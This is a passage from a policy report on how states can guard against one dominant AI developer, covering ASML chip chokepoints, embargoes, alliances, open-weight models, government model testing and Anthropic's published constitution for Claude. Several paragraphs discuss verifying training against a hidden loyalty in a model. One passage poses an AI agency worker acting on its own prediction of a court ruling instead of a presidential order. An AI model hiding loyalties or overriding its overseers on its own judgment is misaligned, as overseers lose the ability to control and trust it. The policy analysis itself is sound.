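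The best-known supply-chain chokepoint is the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2026), these machines could serve as a "weapon" to cut any country off from advanced AI chips. Dylan, who formerly led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this idea in *Challenges to Chokepoints* by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about negotiations between 2022 and 2024.

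In those talks, the United States wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from selling some of its older machines to China. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 but let shipments continue for a time, and China's share of sales of these machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. Washington then extended its own export rules to some of the machines, which it could do because ASML relies on American technology, including a light source made in San Diego. The former US officials had held back mostly because they wanted to stay on good terms with allies. None of them gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

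Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a country leverage only if the stronger power has no easy substitute, it would lose more from a cut-off than the country imposing it, and that country can withstand retaliation. The Dutch could not meet the last two conditions. This is one case, under a president who valued alliances, and the talks were about sales to China, not access to AI. ASML may also gain leverage as demand for chips grows.

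Even a successful embargo would be a poor remedy against one dominant developer. It would stop new chip factories from opening but leave existing data centres running, so it could take years to have much effect. It would also hit the leader's rivals, which need the same chips, so the leader's relative position might improve if it already had the most compute. Cutting off the supply of South Korean memory chips would work faster, since factories need them for the AI chips they are making now. Brookings advises against using such dependencies as threats at all, because doing so would invite the confrontation that smaller powers want to avoid.

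Chatham House suggests that many countries should align themselves with either the United States or China and offer developers specialized capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term access. A contract would help if the developer wanted to drop a foreign customer, but not against an export order, which the developer must obey whatever it has promised.

Alliances can also restrict smaller members. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. According to Brookings, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with those of the United States. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. If it adopted that policy, allies might have to choose between American protection and building an alternative together.

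Japan and the EU are trying to develop their own AI models. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing AI for robots and industry, but its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which the US government can control. The EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for AI "gigafactories" and hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from investors. Brookings compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies expect to invest in 2026.

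Downloading an open-weight model is much cheaper and works immediately. It is also the most dependable protection against another June cut-off, because no foreign government can recall a copy that already runs on local computers. A country that relied on one would be several months behind in cyber defence, would still need imported chips to expand, and would depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. For most states, market reversibility matters more than political reversibility, because they can choose among rival developers but cannot control any of them.

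### Safeguards that add practical power

A home state can do more to prepare, beginning with its own technical staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examine models before release since 2024, and many other developers agreed to this in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. The Dutch negotiations suggest that a good team can be small. Dylan's interviewees named technical skill as one source of Dutch influence, and one described a "small but smart set of officials" who could hold their own on many questions. Legislators could check how good government testers are by having an independent laboratory hide faults in a model and counting how many the testers find. The James Madison Institute wants the testing to remain voluntary because it expects that any government power to block models would become a political tool.

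Testers can examine only the models they know about. Cotra's proposal that developers sell any model they use internally would reduce secrecy, but somebody would have to check that the model on sale was the one the company's researchers used. A rule based on training compute would miss some differences between versions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* explains that developers can change what a model does with later training that uses little compute, or arrange their work to stay below a threshold. An inspector would therefore need a list of every version in use and records of the chips each one ran on. Cloud companies could confirm how much compute a developer had used, but not what its models were doing. A government agency or licensed auditor would have to inspect the rest on site.

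Cotra also wants developers to train AI to obey the law over the company that made it. This could stop a chief executive from using the company's AI against the state, but the law is not always clear. After President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, almost a month passed before a judge blocked the directive. During that month, an AI working at an agency would have had to choose between obeying the president and acting on its own prediction of the court's ruling. Such an AI would not protect foreigners either, since one that put US law first would have helped to enforce the June cut-off.

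Verifying this kind of training is harder than checking a list of models, since tests alone cannot rule out a hidden loyalty. Inspectors would need to see the training data, the instructions and the changes made at each stage, and have enough skill to notice what was missing. They could then compare a digital fingerprint of the weights they inspected with one from the copy the government received. A match would prove that nobody had switched the model, but not that its training had worked.

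Anthropic has already published a commitment of this sort in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the values the company wants the model to have. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, quotes its instruction that Claude refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". If the training works, a chief executive who wanted to seize power would face resistance from the AI as well as from employees. This would matter most in a company where AI did most of the work.

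Abiri, a law professor, credits Anthropic with serious thought but finds several weaknesses in its constitution. Anthropic wrote it and can rewrite it, and in most matters it ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of its customers. Voluntary principles can also change when money is at stake. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called advertising a last resort, but in January 2026 OpenAI announced personalized advertisements.

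The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The company told *Time* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri takes this to mean that the constitution does not govern the military versions at all. Anthropic's wording allows that some of them receive similar training, but outsiders cannot tell. A model's refusal to help with a coup would matter most in the military. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons came from its contract.

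Anyone can read Anthropic's constitution, but only people with access to the training process can check how closely the company follows it. Employees are in the best position to do so, and they can cite the published text if they report a violation. A government inspector could add an independent check, but the government may not welcome a model that refuses orders. Under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a company could lose government business for building strong refusals into its model.

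Abiri's main objection is that no public body approved the values in the document. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI. The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. A model trained on the public version showed less bias in tests and performed equally well on language and reasoning. This kind of public participation could make the rules more legitimate, but it would not solve the verification problem.

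### Reforming institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see existing institutions as an important source of stability but think they need serious reform. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb a failure or an attack without severe harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience would make legal remedies easier to use, because a hospital system or an army that could work for a month without the leading developer's AI would have less to fear from an order against the company.

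The view that organizations change slowly is more reassuring about customers than about the developer itself. AI systems doing research in a data centre do not have to wait for hospitals to adopt them, so the developer's lead could grow quickly while the rest of society changed little. Governments also change slowly, and an agency may need years to hire engineers, install a second supplier's models and practise an emergency shutdown. In the six-month case, it would have to finish those preparations before the developer's lead began to reinforce itself.
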